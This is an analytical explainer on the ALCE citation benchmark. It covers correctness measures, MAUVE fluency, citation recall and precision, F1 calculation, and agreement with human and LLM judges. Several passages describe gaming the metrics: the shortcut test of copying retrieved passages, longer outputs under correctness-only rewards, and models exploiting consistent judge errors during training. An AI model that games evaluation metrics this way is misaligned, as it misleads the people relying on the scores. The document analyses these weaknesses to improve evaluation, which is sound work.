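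An answer can also contain everything in the reference answer while its citations support none of it. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B with ALCE's scores as rewards. On ASQA, the model scored 41.3 for correctness and 49.5 for citation recall when they rewarded correctness alone. When they also rewarded citations, it scored 40.2 and 77.7. Rewarding citations alone lowered correctness on all three datasets.

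Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how informative and useful an answer is. Liu and colleagues had people judge this in their audit of search engines, but such ratings are hard to automate. As a substitute, ALCE measures correctness by comparing the answer with the dataset's reference. The references differ in form, so each dataset needs its own method.

| Dataset | Reference | Measure | Method of comparison |
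|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Several short answers | Exact-match recall | Search for each short answer in the text |
| QAMPARI | A list of items | Precision and recall-5 | Match each item with the list |
| ELI5 | One long answer from Reddit | Claim recall | Entailment of three sub-claims |

### Exact-match recall in ASQA

Exact-match recall, or EM recall, is the share of a question's short answers that appear word for word in the response. The question about the US has two, "July 2, 1776" and "September 3, 1783". A response that gives only the first date scores 1/2, and one that gives both scores 1.

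The program standardizes details such as capitalization and punctuation before it searches, and it accepts any alternative wording that the dataset lists. This search takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it does not check meaning. It would miss "the second of July 1776" unless the dataset listed that form, and it would count "Congress did not vote on July 2, 1776" as correct.

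EM recall also doesn't penalize wrong answers. A response that lists ten dates scores 1 if it includes the two correct ones. When Huang and colleagues rewarded a model only for correctness, its ASQA responses averaged 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 51. They interpret this as an attempt to capture more of the reference answers.

The ASQA paper also proposed a measure that uses a question-answering model to find the short answers in a response. Gao and colleagues found it less stable than the text search.

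### Precision and recall-5 in QAMPARI

QAMPARI answers are lists, so a program can count the wrong items as well as the missing ones. Let $t$ be the number of items in the reference list, $t'$ the number in the system's list, and $h$ the number of the system's items that are correct. Huang and colleagues write the two measures as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h}{t'} \qquad \text{recall-5} = \frac{\min(h, 5)}{\min(t, 5)}$$

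Suppose the reference list for Gong Li has 13 films, and a system names eight, four of them correctly. Its precision is 4/8. Ordinary recall would be 4/13, or about 0.31, but recall-5 is 4/5. One more correct film would raise recall-5 to 1, and further correct films would not change it. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because someone who asks which films Gong Li starred in often wants only a few examples.

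Scoring precision discourages a system from guessing. On QAMPARI, Huang and colleagues used a correctness reward that counted the reference items in a response but did not penalize wrong ones. With that reward alone, recall-5 was 23.1 and precision was 18.1, compared with 17.5 and 20.7 with all the rewards. The lists were also longer, at about 15 tokens instead of 11.

### Claim recall in ELI5

ELI5 has no short answers to search for. Earlier work scored it with ROUGE, a family of measures based on shared words. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the response and the reference, even if other words come between them. But two people can explain the same thing in different words, and a text on the right subject shares many words with the reference whether or not it answers the question.

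Gao and colleagues instead break each reference answer into three sub-claims. They generated these with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, after giving it three examples they had written by hand. They then use the TRUE model to check whether the response entails each sub-claim, and claim recall is the share of sub-claims that it entails. The response is the premise in this check, whereas its sentences are the hypotheses in the citation scores.

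One ELI5 question asks how people can tell whether a sound comes from in front of them or behind them. The sub-claims from the reference answer are, in short:

- A sound is slightly louder in the ear on the side it comes from.
- It reaches the two ears at slightly different times.
- People can't tell a sound exactly in front of them from one exactly behind.

A response that explains loudness and timing scores 2/3. The Reddit answer is a poor guide here because the outer ear alters sounds from the front and the back differently, which helps people tell them apart. A response that explained only the outer ear's role would answer the question better than the reference does, but should score 0/3.

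To compare claim recall with ROUGE-L, Gao and colleagues scored four kinds of response, one of which was a copy of the first passage that the search returned:

| Response | ROUGE-L | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five retrieved passages | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| ChatGPT with the five best passages | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA-13B, an open model without instruction training | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Copy of the top passage | 19.1 | 3.0 |

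The copied passage scores close behind ChatGPT and ahead of LLaMA-13B on ROUGE-L, but comes last on claim recall. Claim recall also rises with better passages, while ROUGE-L hardly changes. Part of that rise results from the selection method, however, because Gao and colleagues picked the five best passages by how many of the sub-claims they contained.

In a manual check of 40 questions, 112 of the 120 sub-claims (93%) were relevant to the question and faithful to the reference answer. This shows that the sub-claims are mostly sound, but not that they are complete. Three sub-claims averaging 14 words each can't cover everything in a typical 131-word ELI5 answer, and an open-ended question may have good answers that the reference doesn't mention.

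The entailment step is less reliable. On responses to the same 40 questions, the TRUE model agreed with human labels on 80% of the 120 pairs and got the other 24 wrong. At ChatGPT's claim recall of 12.0, only about 14 of 120 sub-claims would be entailed. If that were the true share, a program that labeled every sub-claim as not entailed would be right 88% of the time. Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 sub-claims the responses contained, so the 80% agreement is weak evidence of how well the model recognizes a covered claim.

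Correctness, like EM recall and recall-5, does not depend on where the information came from. The five passages ChatGPT received on ELI5 contained 9.6% of the sub-claims on average, yet its responses scored 12.0 for correctness. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap and attribute it to knowledge the model acquired in training. Errors by the TRUE model could also explain some of the gap.

### Fluency and MAUVE

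ALCE measures fluency with MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE*. It compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones. A language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its features, and a clustering algorithm groups similar embeddings. Let $P$ be the distribution of the human texts over the groups and $Q$ the distribution of the machine texts. MAUVE mixes the two in every proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

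$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1 - \lambda) Q$$

Each mixture gives one point on a curve,

$$\left( e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)} \right)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and $c$ is a positive constant. The score is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. ALCE reports it on a scale of 0 to 100.

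To score fluency, Gao and colleagues join each question to the system's response and, separately, to the reference answer, then keep the first 100 words of each text. They found that longer texts gave unstable results on ELI5, where some human answers are extremely long. The end of a typical ELI5 answer therefore doesn't affect the fluency score. QAMPARI has no fluency score because its answers are lists.

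MAUVE scores a set of responses as a whole, so it can't identify a badly written one. The score also reflects any difference from the human answers that the embeddings capture, including length. On ASQA, the small open model Alpaca-7B scored 84.2 and GPT-4 scored 67.1, though Alpaca-7B is unlikely to write better than GPT-4. GPT-4's responses averaged 32 words, Alpaca's 52 and the human answers 65, so length probably explains part of the gap.

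Human ratings also suggest that MAUVE exaggerates differences in fluency. Gao and colleagues had people rate the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 5, which they describe as a measure of fluency and relevance rather than correctness. On ASQA, the three systems they tested all had average ratings between 3.7 and 3.9. Their MAUVE scores were 66.6 for ChatGPT, 77.0 for ChatGPT with a step that picks the best-cited of four responses, and 82.6 for Vicuna-13B, an open instruction-tuned model.

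MAUVE scores also vary a good deal between runs. Over three runs on ELI5, Vicuna-13B's MAUVE score averaged 58.2 with a standard deviation of 25.1, while its claim recall had a standard deviation of 0.3. When Huang and colleagues ran ChatGPT on ASQA, their EM recall and citation recall were within about a point of Gao and colleagues' figures, but their MAUVE score was 76.5, compared with 66.6.

Length doesn't explain every odd result. ChatGPT scored only 32.6 on ELI5 when it answered without passages, which Gao and colleagues attribute to longer responses. But those responses averaged 108 words, only slightly more than the 103-word average of the best-cited ChatGPT responses, which scored 56.1.

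Studies of MAUVE outside ALCE have had mixed results. In the original tests, the score fell steadily as GPT-2 wrote longer texts. Pillutla and colleagues considered this correct because long texts from such models tend to wander off the subject. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that MAUVE's clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes. According to *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), some versions of MAUVE fail to penalize texts that stop too early, and a version that uses RoBERTa embeddings is insensitive to sentence order. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) reports that weaker embedding models can inflate the score.

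Gao and colleagues list MAUVE's instability and sensitivity to length among the limitations of their benchmark. They use it mainly as a sanity check, noting that nearly all the systems have good fluency scores and then comparing them by correctness and citation quality. Later papers on training models to cite often gave MAUVE even less weight. Huang, Hu and colleagues cite its unreliability and report it only in an appendix. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also leaves it out of the main results, which cover correctness and citation quality.

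### The shortcut test

Gao and colleagues tested whether the three kinds of score together would expose a system that games the citation scores. They tried two shortcuts on ASQA that don't use a language model to write the answer. One returns the top retrieved passage, and the other returns only that passage's first two sentences. Both cite that passage.

| Response | MAUVE | EM recall | Citation recall | Citation precision |
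|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 63.0 |
| Top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

The citation scores are almost perfect because a passage entails its own sentences. The missing points presumably come from errors by the TRUE model or the program that splits the text into sentences.

ChatGPT's precision of 63.0 conflicts with the 72.5 in the main results, though its other three scores match. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, and 63.0 may be left over from an earlier calculation. Both figures are far below the shortcuts' scores, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome of the test.

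Each shortcut clearly fails on only one of the two measures, although Gao and colleagues write in their appendix that fluency and correctness both drop dramatically. The two-sentence answer has a slightly higher MAUVE score than ChatGPT, so only its low EM recall reveals the problem. The full passage has an EM recall of 35.1, just 5.3 points below ChatGPT's and higher than that of eight of the eleven open models that Gao and colleagues tested on ASQA by simply putting the top passages in the prompt.

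Only MAUVE gives the copied passage a clearly low score, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the passage's unnatural length. Reporting correctness and citation quality without MAUVE therefore removes the protection against this shortcut. The best model that Huang, Hu and colleagues trained on all three datasets together had an EM recall of 40.1 on ASQA, with a citation recall of 77.8 and a citation precision of 76.3. In their main table, a copy of the top passage would have scored about five points lower than this model on correctness and more than 20 points higher on both citation measures.

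The test used ASQA only. On ELI5, the copied passage's claim recall of 3.0 would reveal it without any help from MAUVE.

Both shortcuts are also crude, since neither is designed to do well on all the scores at once. The top five passages contain 56.8% of ASQA's short answers, so a program that copied one well-chosen sentence from each of several passages could in principle beat ChatGPT on correctness, keep its citations nearly perfect and match the length of a human answer. The copied sentences might not fit together, but this might not lower the MAUVE score. Gao and colleagues didn't test such a system or one trained to raise all three kinds of score together.

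## What have systems scored, and how should the numbers be read?

Gao and colleagues tested language models from 2023. With five retrieved passages in the prompt, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had a citation recall of about 70 on ASQA, about 50 on ELI5 and 20 to 26 on QAMPARI. Each cell below gives citation recall, then citation precision.

| System | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.6 / 72.5 | 20.5 / 20.9 | 51.1 / 50.0 |
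| GPT-4 | 68.5 / 75.6 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 44.0 / 50.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 62.9 / 61.3 | 15.1 / 15.6 | 38.3 / 37.9 |
| ChatGPT without passages, citations added afterwards | 26.7 / 26.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 15.5 / 15.5 |

The last row is a "closed-book" system, in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. Its citation scores are by far the lowest in the table, but its answers were not the worst. On ELI5 its claim recall was 18.6, compared with 12.0 when ChatGPT had passages to read. Gao and colleagues found that its answers were often correct but unlike any retrieved passage, which made them hard to match with a source. They also found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the models that received them.

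Small differences in the table mean little. Gao and colleagues ran ChatGPT three times with different worked examples, and its recall had a standard deviation of 1.1 points on ASQA and 4.2 on ELI5. They ran GPT-4 only once because of the cost. ChatGPT's 7.1-point lead over GPT-4 in recall on ELI5 is therefore weak evidence that it cited better on that dataset.

Scores from different datasets can't be compared directly either. QAMPARI scores are low partly because the models listed many wrong items, which a passage shouldn't support. But when Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the five best passages from the top 100, 36.9% of its items were correct and citation recall was only 24.1, so at least a third of the correct items had no support that the TRUE model detected. ChatGPT may have cited the wrong passages, or the TRUE model may have misclassified the unusual hypotheses that ALCE builds from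 list items.

### What "50% of the time" means

The abstract of the ALCE paper reports that on ELI5 even the best models "lack complete citation support 50% of the time". The introduction states that around 50% of the "generations" of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are not fully supported. The figure comes from citation recall, which is an average over sentences. It means that about half of the sentences in a typical ChatGPT answer had full support from their citations, not that half of the answers contain an unsupported sentence.

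The share of answers in which every sentence has full support can't exceed 51.1%, and it would reach that level only if every other answer had no supported sentences. If each answer had four sentences, and each sentence had a 51.1% chance of support independently of the others, only about 7% of answers would have full support ($0.511^4 \approx 0.07$). Support probably clusters in the answers for which the search went well, so the true share, which Gao and colleagues don't report, is likely to be higher than 7%.

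The half of the sentences that lack full citation support aren't necessarily false. They include sentences with no citation, with one unsupported detail, or that the TRUE model misclassified. The "best models" are also the best only under ordinary prompting, since a version of ChatGPT that picked the best-cited of four answers had a recall of 69.3.

### The gap between recall and precision

The difference between the two scores gives a clue to how a system cites. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $m$ have exactly one citation and the rest have none. If the citations support $e$ of the sentences, then

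$$R = \frac{e}{n} \qquad P = \frac{e}{m} \qquad \frac{R}{P} = \frac{m}{n}$$

For example, if an answer has ten sentences, eight of them have one citation each, and six of those eight are supported, recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.75. Recall divided by precision is 0.8, the share of sentences with a citation. When no sentence has more than one citation, precision can't be lower than recall, and any gap between them comes from uncited sentences.

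Citation recall and precision match in all three closed-book results because every sentence has exactly one citation, so $m = n$. Huang, Feng and colleagues built similar systems from other models, and their scores also match or nearly match. The method produces this match regardless of how good the citations are.

On ELI5, GPT-4 scored 44.0 for recall and 50.1 for precision, so its recall was 0.88 times its precision. If it never cited more than one passage per sentence, about 12% of its sentences had no citation. This is a rough estimate, because the published scores are averages over answers and GPT-4 could cite up to three passages per sentence.

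Precision below recall is usually a sign of unnecessary citations. On ASQA, ChatGPT scored 65.3 for recall and 57.4 for precision when it received short extracts from ten passages instead of the full text of five. With more passages available, it may have added more citations than its sentences needed.

The effect of the prompt on ChatGPT's ASQA scores also fits this reading. Gao and colleagues' full instruction requires the model to cite at least one passage in each sentence, while a shorter version only requires it to cite properly. Recall was 73.6 with the full instruction and 69.6 with the short one, but precision hardly changed. Removing the two worked examples had a similar effect. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT left more sentences uncited when the prompt contained less guidance.

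Several things can disguise or imitate these patterns:

- An answer with no citations at all scores 0 on both measures, so it lowers both averages without creating a gap.
- A citation of a passage that doesn't exist has the same effect as a missing citation.
- Unsupported sentences may have more citations than supported ones. If one sentence has a single good citation and another has three bad ones, recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/4, although no citation is surplus in ALCE's sense.
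- Uncited sentences and surplus citations can cancel out. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, two of them uncited, and the other eight have one citation each. Six of the eight are supported. If two of those six also cite a useless second passage, recall is 6/10 and precision is 6/10.

Near-equal scores such as ChatGPT's 73.6 and 72.5 on ASQA therefore don't show that it gave every sentence exactly one citation.

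### Citation F1

Many later papers combine the two scores into a single number, citation F1, which Gao and colleagues did not report. Huang, Feng and colleagues define it as the harmonic mean of citation precision and citation recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it lies closer to the lower of the two scores. A system with a recall of 90 and a precision of 30 has an F1 of 45, whereas the ordinary average would be 60. High recall therefore does less to make up for very poor precision. F1 also treats the two scores as equally important, although Gao and colleagues gave priority to recall. A system with a recall of 90 and a precision of 45 has the same F1 as one with those scores reversed.

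There are two ways to calculate F1 for a whole dataset, and they can give different results. One is to average recall and precision over all the answers and then combine the two averages. The other is to calculate F1 for each answer and average the results. Suppose a system gives two answers. The first has one supported sentence with two citations, one good and one useless, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. The second has two sentences, one with a good citation and one with none, so its recall is 50% and its precision is 100%. The first method gives an F1 of 75%, and the second gives about 67%.

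| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Second answer | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Average of the two answers | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The average F1 is 2/3, or about 67 on ALCE's scale. Computing F1 from the average recall and average precision instead gives 3/4, or 75. The second method never gives a lower result than the first, and the difference grows when recall and precision vary in opposite directions from one answer to the next.

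A reader can sometimes tell which method a paper used to calculate F1. The harmonic mean of two numbers always lies between them, so an F1 below both the average recall and the average precision must come from calculating F1 for each answer and then averaging. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports results of both kinds. Its F1 scores on ALCE match the harmonic mean of the average recall and precision. On part of LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for citing exact extracts from long documents, it reports a recall of 27.0, a precision of 34.4 and an F1 of 26.1, which is below both and so must have been averaged across answers.

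### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Danilevsky and colleagues at IBM tested a citation tool built on Granite 3.2, a model with 8 billion parameters. The tool is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes the model for one task. It takes a finished answer and a set of passages and lists the passage sentences that support each sentence of the answer. It can therefore add citations to text from any model.

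Two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, first answered ELI5 questions with citations. Those citations were then removed, and the adapter supplied its own for the same text.

| Answer written by | Citations by | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | 61.4 | 58.1 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Granite adapter | 54.8 | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Mixtral-8x22B | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
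| Mixtral-8x22B | Granite adapter | 54.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 |

Keeping the text fixed is a good design because it removes differences in writing style and sentence length. Danilevsky and colleagues conclude that the adapter performs on par with the much larger models, and the F1 scores support this. But F1 combines recall and precision, and the adapter's recall is 7 to 8 points lower while its precision is 7 to 8 points higher. The larger models did better by the priorities of Gao and colleagues, who put recall first.

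The adapter probably left more sentences uncited, because it cites only where it finds support. Its ratios of recall to precision are 0.83 and 0.78, so if it gave each sentence at most one citation, it left roughly a fifth of them uncited.

These results show only modest progress since 2023. The models received the five best passages for each question rather than the top five from an ordinary search, so the fair comparison is with ChatGPT under the same condition. ChatGPT's recall was then 57.8 and its precision 56.0, for an F1 of 56.9. Llama-3.1-70B scored about 3 points higher and Mixtral-8x22B about 5 points higher, but ChatGPT's recall on this test varied by about 4 points between runs. Comparing them with ChatGPT's F1 of 50.5 with ordinary search would make the improvement look two to three times as large.

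Models trained to cite score higher. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a citation F1 of 84.9 on ASQA for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to correct its own citations. The reported improvement over GPT-4 of up to 18% is relative, since GPT-4 scored 71.9, a difference of 13 points. The GPT-4 score comes from the single run in 2023, which used the June 2023 version of the model with five passages, so beating it shows little about how the trained model would compare with a frontier model from 2026.

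### Why published scores are hard to compare

The same model can receive very different scores in different papers. Three groups prompted LLaMA-2-7B-Chat without further training and measured its citations on ALCE. The F1 scores in the first row are calculated from the published averages for recall and precision.

| Source | ASQA F1 | ELI5 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 49.1 | 17.1 |
| Huang, Feng and colleagues | 53.7 | 17.4 |
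| Peng and colleagues | 49.9 | 38.2 |

The ASQA scores are within 5 points of one another, but one of the ELI5 scores is more than twice each of the other two. All three groups used the T5-11B entailment model as the judge, so the difference is unlikely to come from the judge. Peng and colleagues also report higher correctness for the model on ELI5 (17.7, compared with 10.9 and 12.5), which could mean it had better passages. But better passages raised ChatGPT's F1 on ELI5 by only about 6 points, so they probably don't account for the whole difference.

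Gao and colleagues measured how some changes of setup affect the scores:

| Change | System and dataset | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five passages to best five | ChatGPT, ELI5 | 51.1 → 57.8 | 50.0 → 56.0 |
| Top five passages to best five | ChatGPT, ASQA | 73.6 → 74.5 | 72.5 → 72.7 |
| Five passages to 20 | GPT-4, ASQA | 68.5 → 73.0 | 75.6 → 76.5 |
| Five passages to 20 | ChatGPT-16K, ASQA | 76.2 → 73.7 | 76.5 → 73.5 |
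| Short instruction to full instruction | ChatGPT, ASQA | 69.6 → 73.6 | 73.2 → 72.5 |

Extra passages raised GPT-4's scores but slightly lowered those of ChatGPT-16K, a version of ChatGPT with a longer context window. No fixed correction would therefore make results with different numbers of passages comparable.

Scores also depend on which questions are tested. Recall for a single answer lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. With 1,000 random questions, the 95% margin of error is at most about 3 points. With 100, it could be up to 10 points. Testing two systems on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

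Cutting the output at the first newline can have a much larger effect on models that write in several paragraphs. If a paper's evaluation omits this rule, such a model can score far higher with the same citations.

Some papers use similar names for metrics that measure different things. Some use an LLM judge, and *Large Language Model Sourcing* describes a metric that calculates citation recall and precision for claims smaller than a sentence. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for models with long context windows, takes its citation questions from ALCE's ASQA and QAMPARI sets but reports a single average of correctness and citation quality. ChatGPT's ASQA scores of 40.4 for correctness, 73.6 for citation recall and 72.5 for citation precision would average 62.2, which is not comparable with a citation F1 of 62.2.

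## How well do the citation scores agree with human judges?

Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's citation scores with human judgements and found that the averages usually differed by no more than about two points. Agreement was lower on individual cases, where the automatic verdict matched the human one for 85.1% of sentences and 77.6% of citations.

### The human study

Gao and colleagues drew 100 random examples from ASQA and ELI5 and hired annotators through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, for an average of $20 an hour. The annotators judged answers from ChatGPT, Vicuna-13B and "reranked" ChatGPT, the version that keeps the best-cited of four answers. Besides rating each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, they had two tasks:

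- Read a sentence with all the passages it cites, and decide whether the passages together fully support it.
- Read a sentence with one of the passages it cites, and decide whether that passage gives full, partial or no support.

Human citation precision credits partial support as long as the whole sentence has full support.

| Dataset | System | Recall, human | Recall, ALCE | Precision, human | Precision, ALCE |
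|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| ASQA | ChatGPT, reranked | 79.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| ASQA | Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT, reranked | 59.7 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| ELI5 | Vicuna-13B | 13.4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 18.1 |

The human and automatic citation scores ranked the three systems in the same order on both datasets. The systems' helpfulness ratings barely differed. On ELI5, all three averaged between 3.5 and 3.6, even though annotators found full support for only 13.4% of Vicuna-13B's sentences. Readers therefore can't reliably judge an answer's citations by how helpful the answer seems.

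### Agreement on single sentences and citations

Two judges who both accept most sentences will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given how often each judge accepts, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa between the citation scores and the human judgments was 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Gao and colleagues describe these as substantial and moderate agreement.

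They also report that ALCE rejected 82.3% of the sentences that people considered unsupported, and that people agreed with 84.2% of ALCE's rejections. These figures can be used to estimate $u$, the share of all sentences that people considered unsupported. As shares of all sentences, ALCE accepted $0.177u$ against the human verdict and rejected $0.823u/0.842 - 0.823u \approx 0.154u$ against it. Together these make up the 14.9% of sentences on which the verdicts differ, so $u \approx 0.45$.

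The corresponding figures for citations are 75.6% and 66.1%. The same calculation gives these shares, rounded to whole numbers:

| Verdicts | Sentences | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Both give 1 | 48% | 51% |
| Both give 0 | 37% | 27% |
| Only the annotators give 1 | 7% | 14% |
| Only ALCE gives 1 | 8% | 9% |

Calculating kappa from these shares gives almost exactly the published values, so the reconstruction is probably correct.

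ALCE scores sentences too strictly about as often as too leniently, so the errors nearly cancel in the average. It scores citations too strictly more often than too leniently. People also gave a 0 to 66.1% of the citations that ALCE scored 0, so about a third of those scores were too strict.

Gao and colleagues attribute the false alarms to partial support, which their annotators counted and ALCE doesn't. This is probably only part of the explanation. They call the rejected citations "irrelevant", but the match with the published kappa indicates that the figure covers every citation with a score of 0, including those attached to sentences that ALCE scored as unsupported. When the TRUE model wrongly classifies a sentence as unsupported, all of its citations also score 0.

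ALCE rejected about 13% of the sentences that people considered supported. If those sentences contain the same share of the good citations, they would account for about 8% of all citations, out of the 14% that only the annotators accepted. By this rough estimate, more than half of the false alarms occur because ALCE wrongly rejected the whole sentence, and a model that recognized partial support would not remove them.

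Some of the errors about sentences may come from missing context, because the annotators saw the question and the TRUE model didn't.

The 85.1% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two annotators agreed with each other, which Gao and colleagues do not report. If careful readers agreed on only 90% of sentences, there would be little room for improvement. The figure may also include sentences without citations, which automatically score 0 under both methods.

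### Ranking systems and judging sentences

Gao and colleagues conclude that improvements in ALCE's citation scores translate into improvements in human preferences. This claim is about averages over whole systems, so it could be true even if many verdicts on single sentences were wrong, as long as the errors canceled out.

The study supports this claim for three systems. Vicuna-13B was at least 23 points behind ChatGPT on every human citation score, so almost any reasonable metric would have ranked it last. The only closer comparison is between ordinary and reranked ChatGPT, whose human scores differed by 4.6 to 8.9 points. Later papers often compare systems whose scores are closer than that.

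Agreement can depend heavily on which systems are compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared the automatic scores of a benchmark for long research reports with experts' preferences. The scores matched the experts' preferences in 83.7% of comparisons between two systems of clearly different quality, but in 43.4% of comparisons between two strong systems of similar quality. The scores covered whole reports rather than only citations, but the same problem could affect any metric whose errors are larger than the difference between two systems.

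Reranking uses the metric to pick the highest-scoring of four answers. It improved ChatGPT's citation recall on both ASQA and ELI5, but ALCE exaggerated the gains. On ASQA, recall rose by 8.6 points according to ALCE but by only 4.6 according to the annotators. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. This selection favors answers with better citations, but also answers that the TRUE model overrates.

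A training method that rewards a model for each sentence depends on the individual verdicts. If each verdict has an 85.1% chance of matching the human one, independently of the others, then all the verdicts on a five-sentence answer match with probability

$$0.851^5 \approx 0.45$$

More than half of such answers would therefore contain at least one sentence with the wrong reward. Random errors would mostly slow training, but consistent errors are more serious because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. Gao and colleagues don't say which kinds of sentence the TRUE model misjudged, so we can't tell from their study how much of the error is consistent.

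### CiteEval and the wider idea of citation quality

Gao and colleagues had annotators judge whether each sentence's citations support it, which is nearly the same test the TRUE model performs. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong test, because a citation can support its sentence and still be poor.

One of their examples is an answer about Newton's first law of motion that cites a passage apparently taken from the script of a science fiction film. The passage supports the sentence that cites it, so an entailment test gives the citation full marks. A passage from a physics textbook was also available and would have been a better source, but ALCE doesn't examine passages the answer doesn't cite.

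ALCE can also score an answer too low because it ignores the uncited passages. If the best available passage proves only half of a sentence, citing it helps the reader more than citing nothing, but ALCE scores both choices the same.

Xu and colleagues also object to penalizing uncited sentences that no retrieved passage could support, such as those that repeat the question, draw a conclusion from earlier sentences or explain that the passages contain no answer.

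To measure citation quality in this wider sense, Xu and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,200 answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3 answered 300 questions from ASQA, ELI5 and MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing search queries. Annotators saw the question, the retrieved passages and the full answer, and worked through each sentence as follows:

1. Decide whether it draws on the retrieved passages, the question, earlier sentences or only the model's own knowledge.
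2. If it draws on the passages, list any citations to add or delete and give a reason for each.
3. Rate the original citations from 1 to 5.

Three people annotated each answer independently, at a total cost of $37,800. Their ratings were fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.774. The annotators found that 13% of sentences did not draw on the retrieved passages.

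Xu and colleagues then built an automatic metric, CiteEval-Auto, which has GPT-4o follow similar steps. They tested it on 1,000 of the answers alongside several earlier metrics. These included ALCE's scores computed with T5-XXL and LQAC, a related metric that used GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

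| Metric | Judge | Single sentences | Sentences with citations only | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE recall | T5-XXL | 0.409 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.329 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.469 | 0.668 |

ALCE's citation precision had a correlation of 0.170 with human judgments for whole answers. Its citation recall correlated much more strongly with them when uncited sentences were included, at 0.409. This suggests that a good part of that correlation comes from uncited sentences, which both people and ALCE score low.

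These correlations are much lower than the agreement Gao and colleagues found. The Pearson correlation for their sentence verdicts, calculated from the shares above, is about 0.70. Xu and colleagues' annotators marked citations down for being redundant or for using a weaker source when a better one was available, faults ALCE wasn't designed to detect. The answers also came from newer models, and 62% of the ratings were the maximum of 5, so the metrics had to pick out a minority of weaker citations. The difference between 0.70 and 0.41 therefore doesn't mean that the TRUE model is worse at judging entailment than Gao and colleagues thought.

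CiteEval-Auto had an advantage in this test. Its prompt contains the reasons for editing and the rating guidelines that the annotators used, and Xu and colleagues fitted part of its formula to human ratings of the other 200 answers. Its high correlation shows that GPT-4o can apply these guidelines fairly well, but not that readers in general would rate citations by them. Xu and colleagues say studies with users are still needed.

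### Does an LLM judge do better than the TRUE model?

LQAC's recall correlates better with the human ratings than ALCE's, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using GPT-4o as the judge, because LQAC also changes the scoring rules. For example, it gives full marks to sentences that need no citation. LQAC's precision had a lower correlation than ALCE's for whole answers (−0.043 versus 0.170).

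Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* by giving the TRUE model and a range of LLMs the same examples. They generated about 161,000 examples from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. For each question, they started with a set of facts that proved the answer. They kept the whole set for full support, removed part of it for partial support, changed it to contradict the answer, or replaced it with unrelated facts. ChatGPT then turned the facts into a short text, and they labelled each text by which of these they had done.

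The table gives F1 scores for recognizing full and partial support. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The TRUE model has no score for partial support because it gives only two verdicts.

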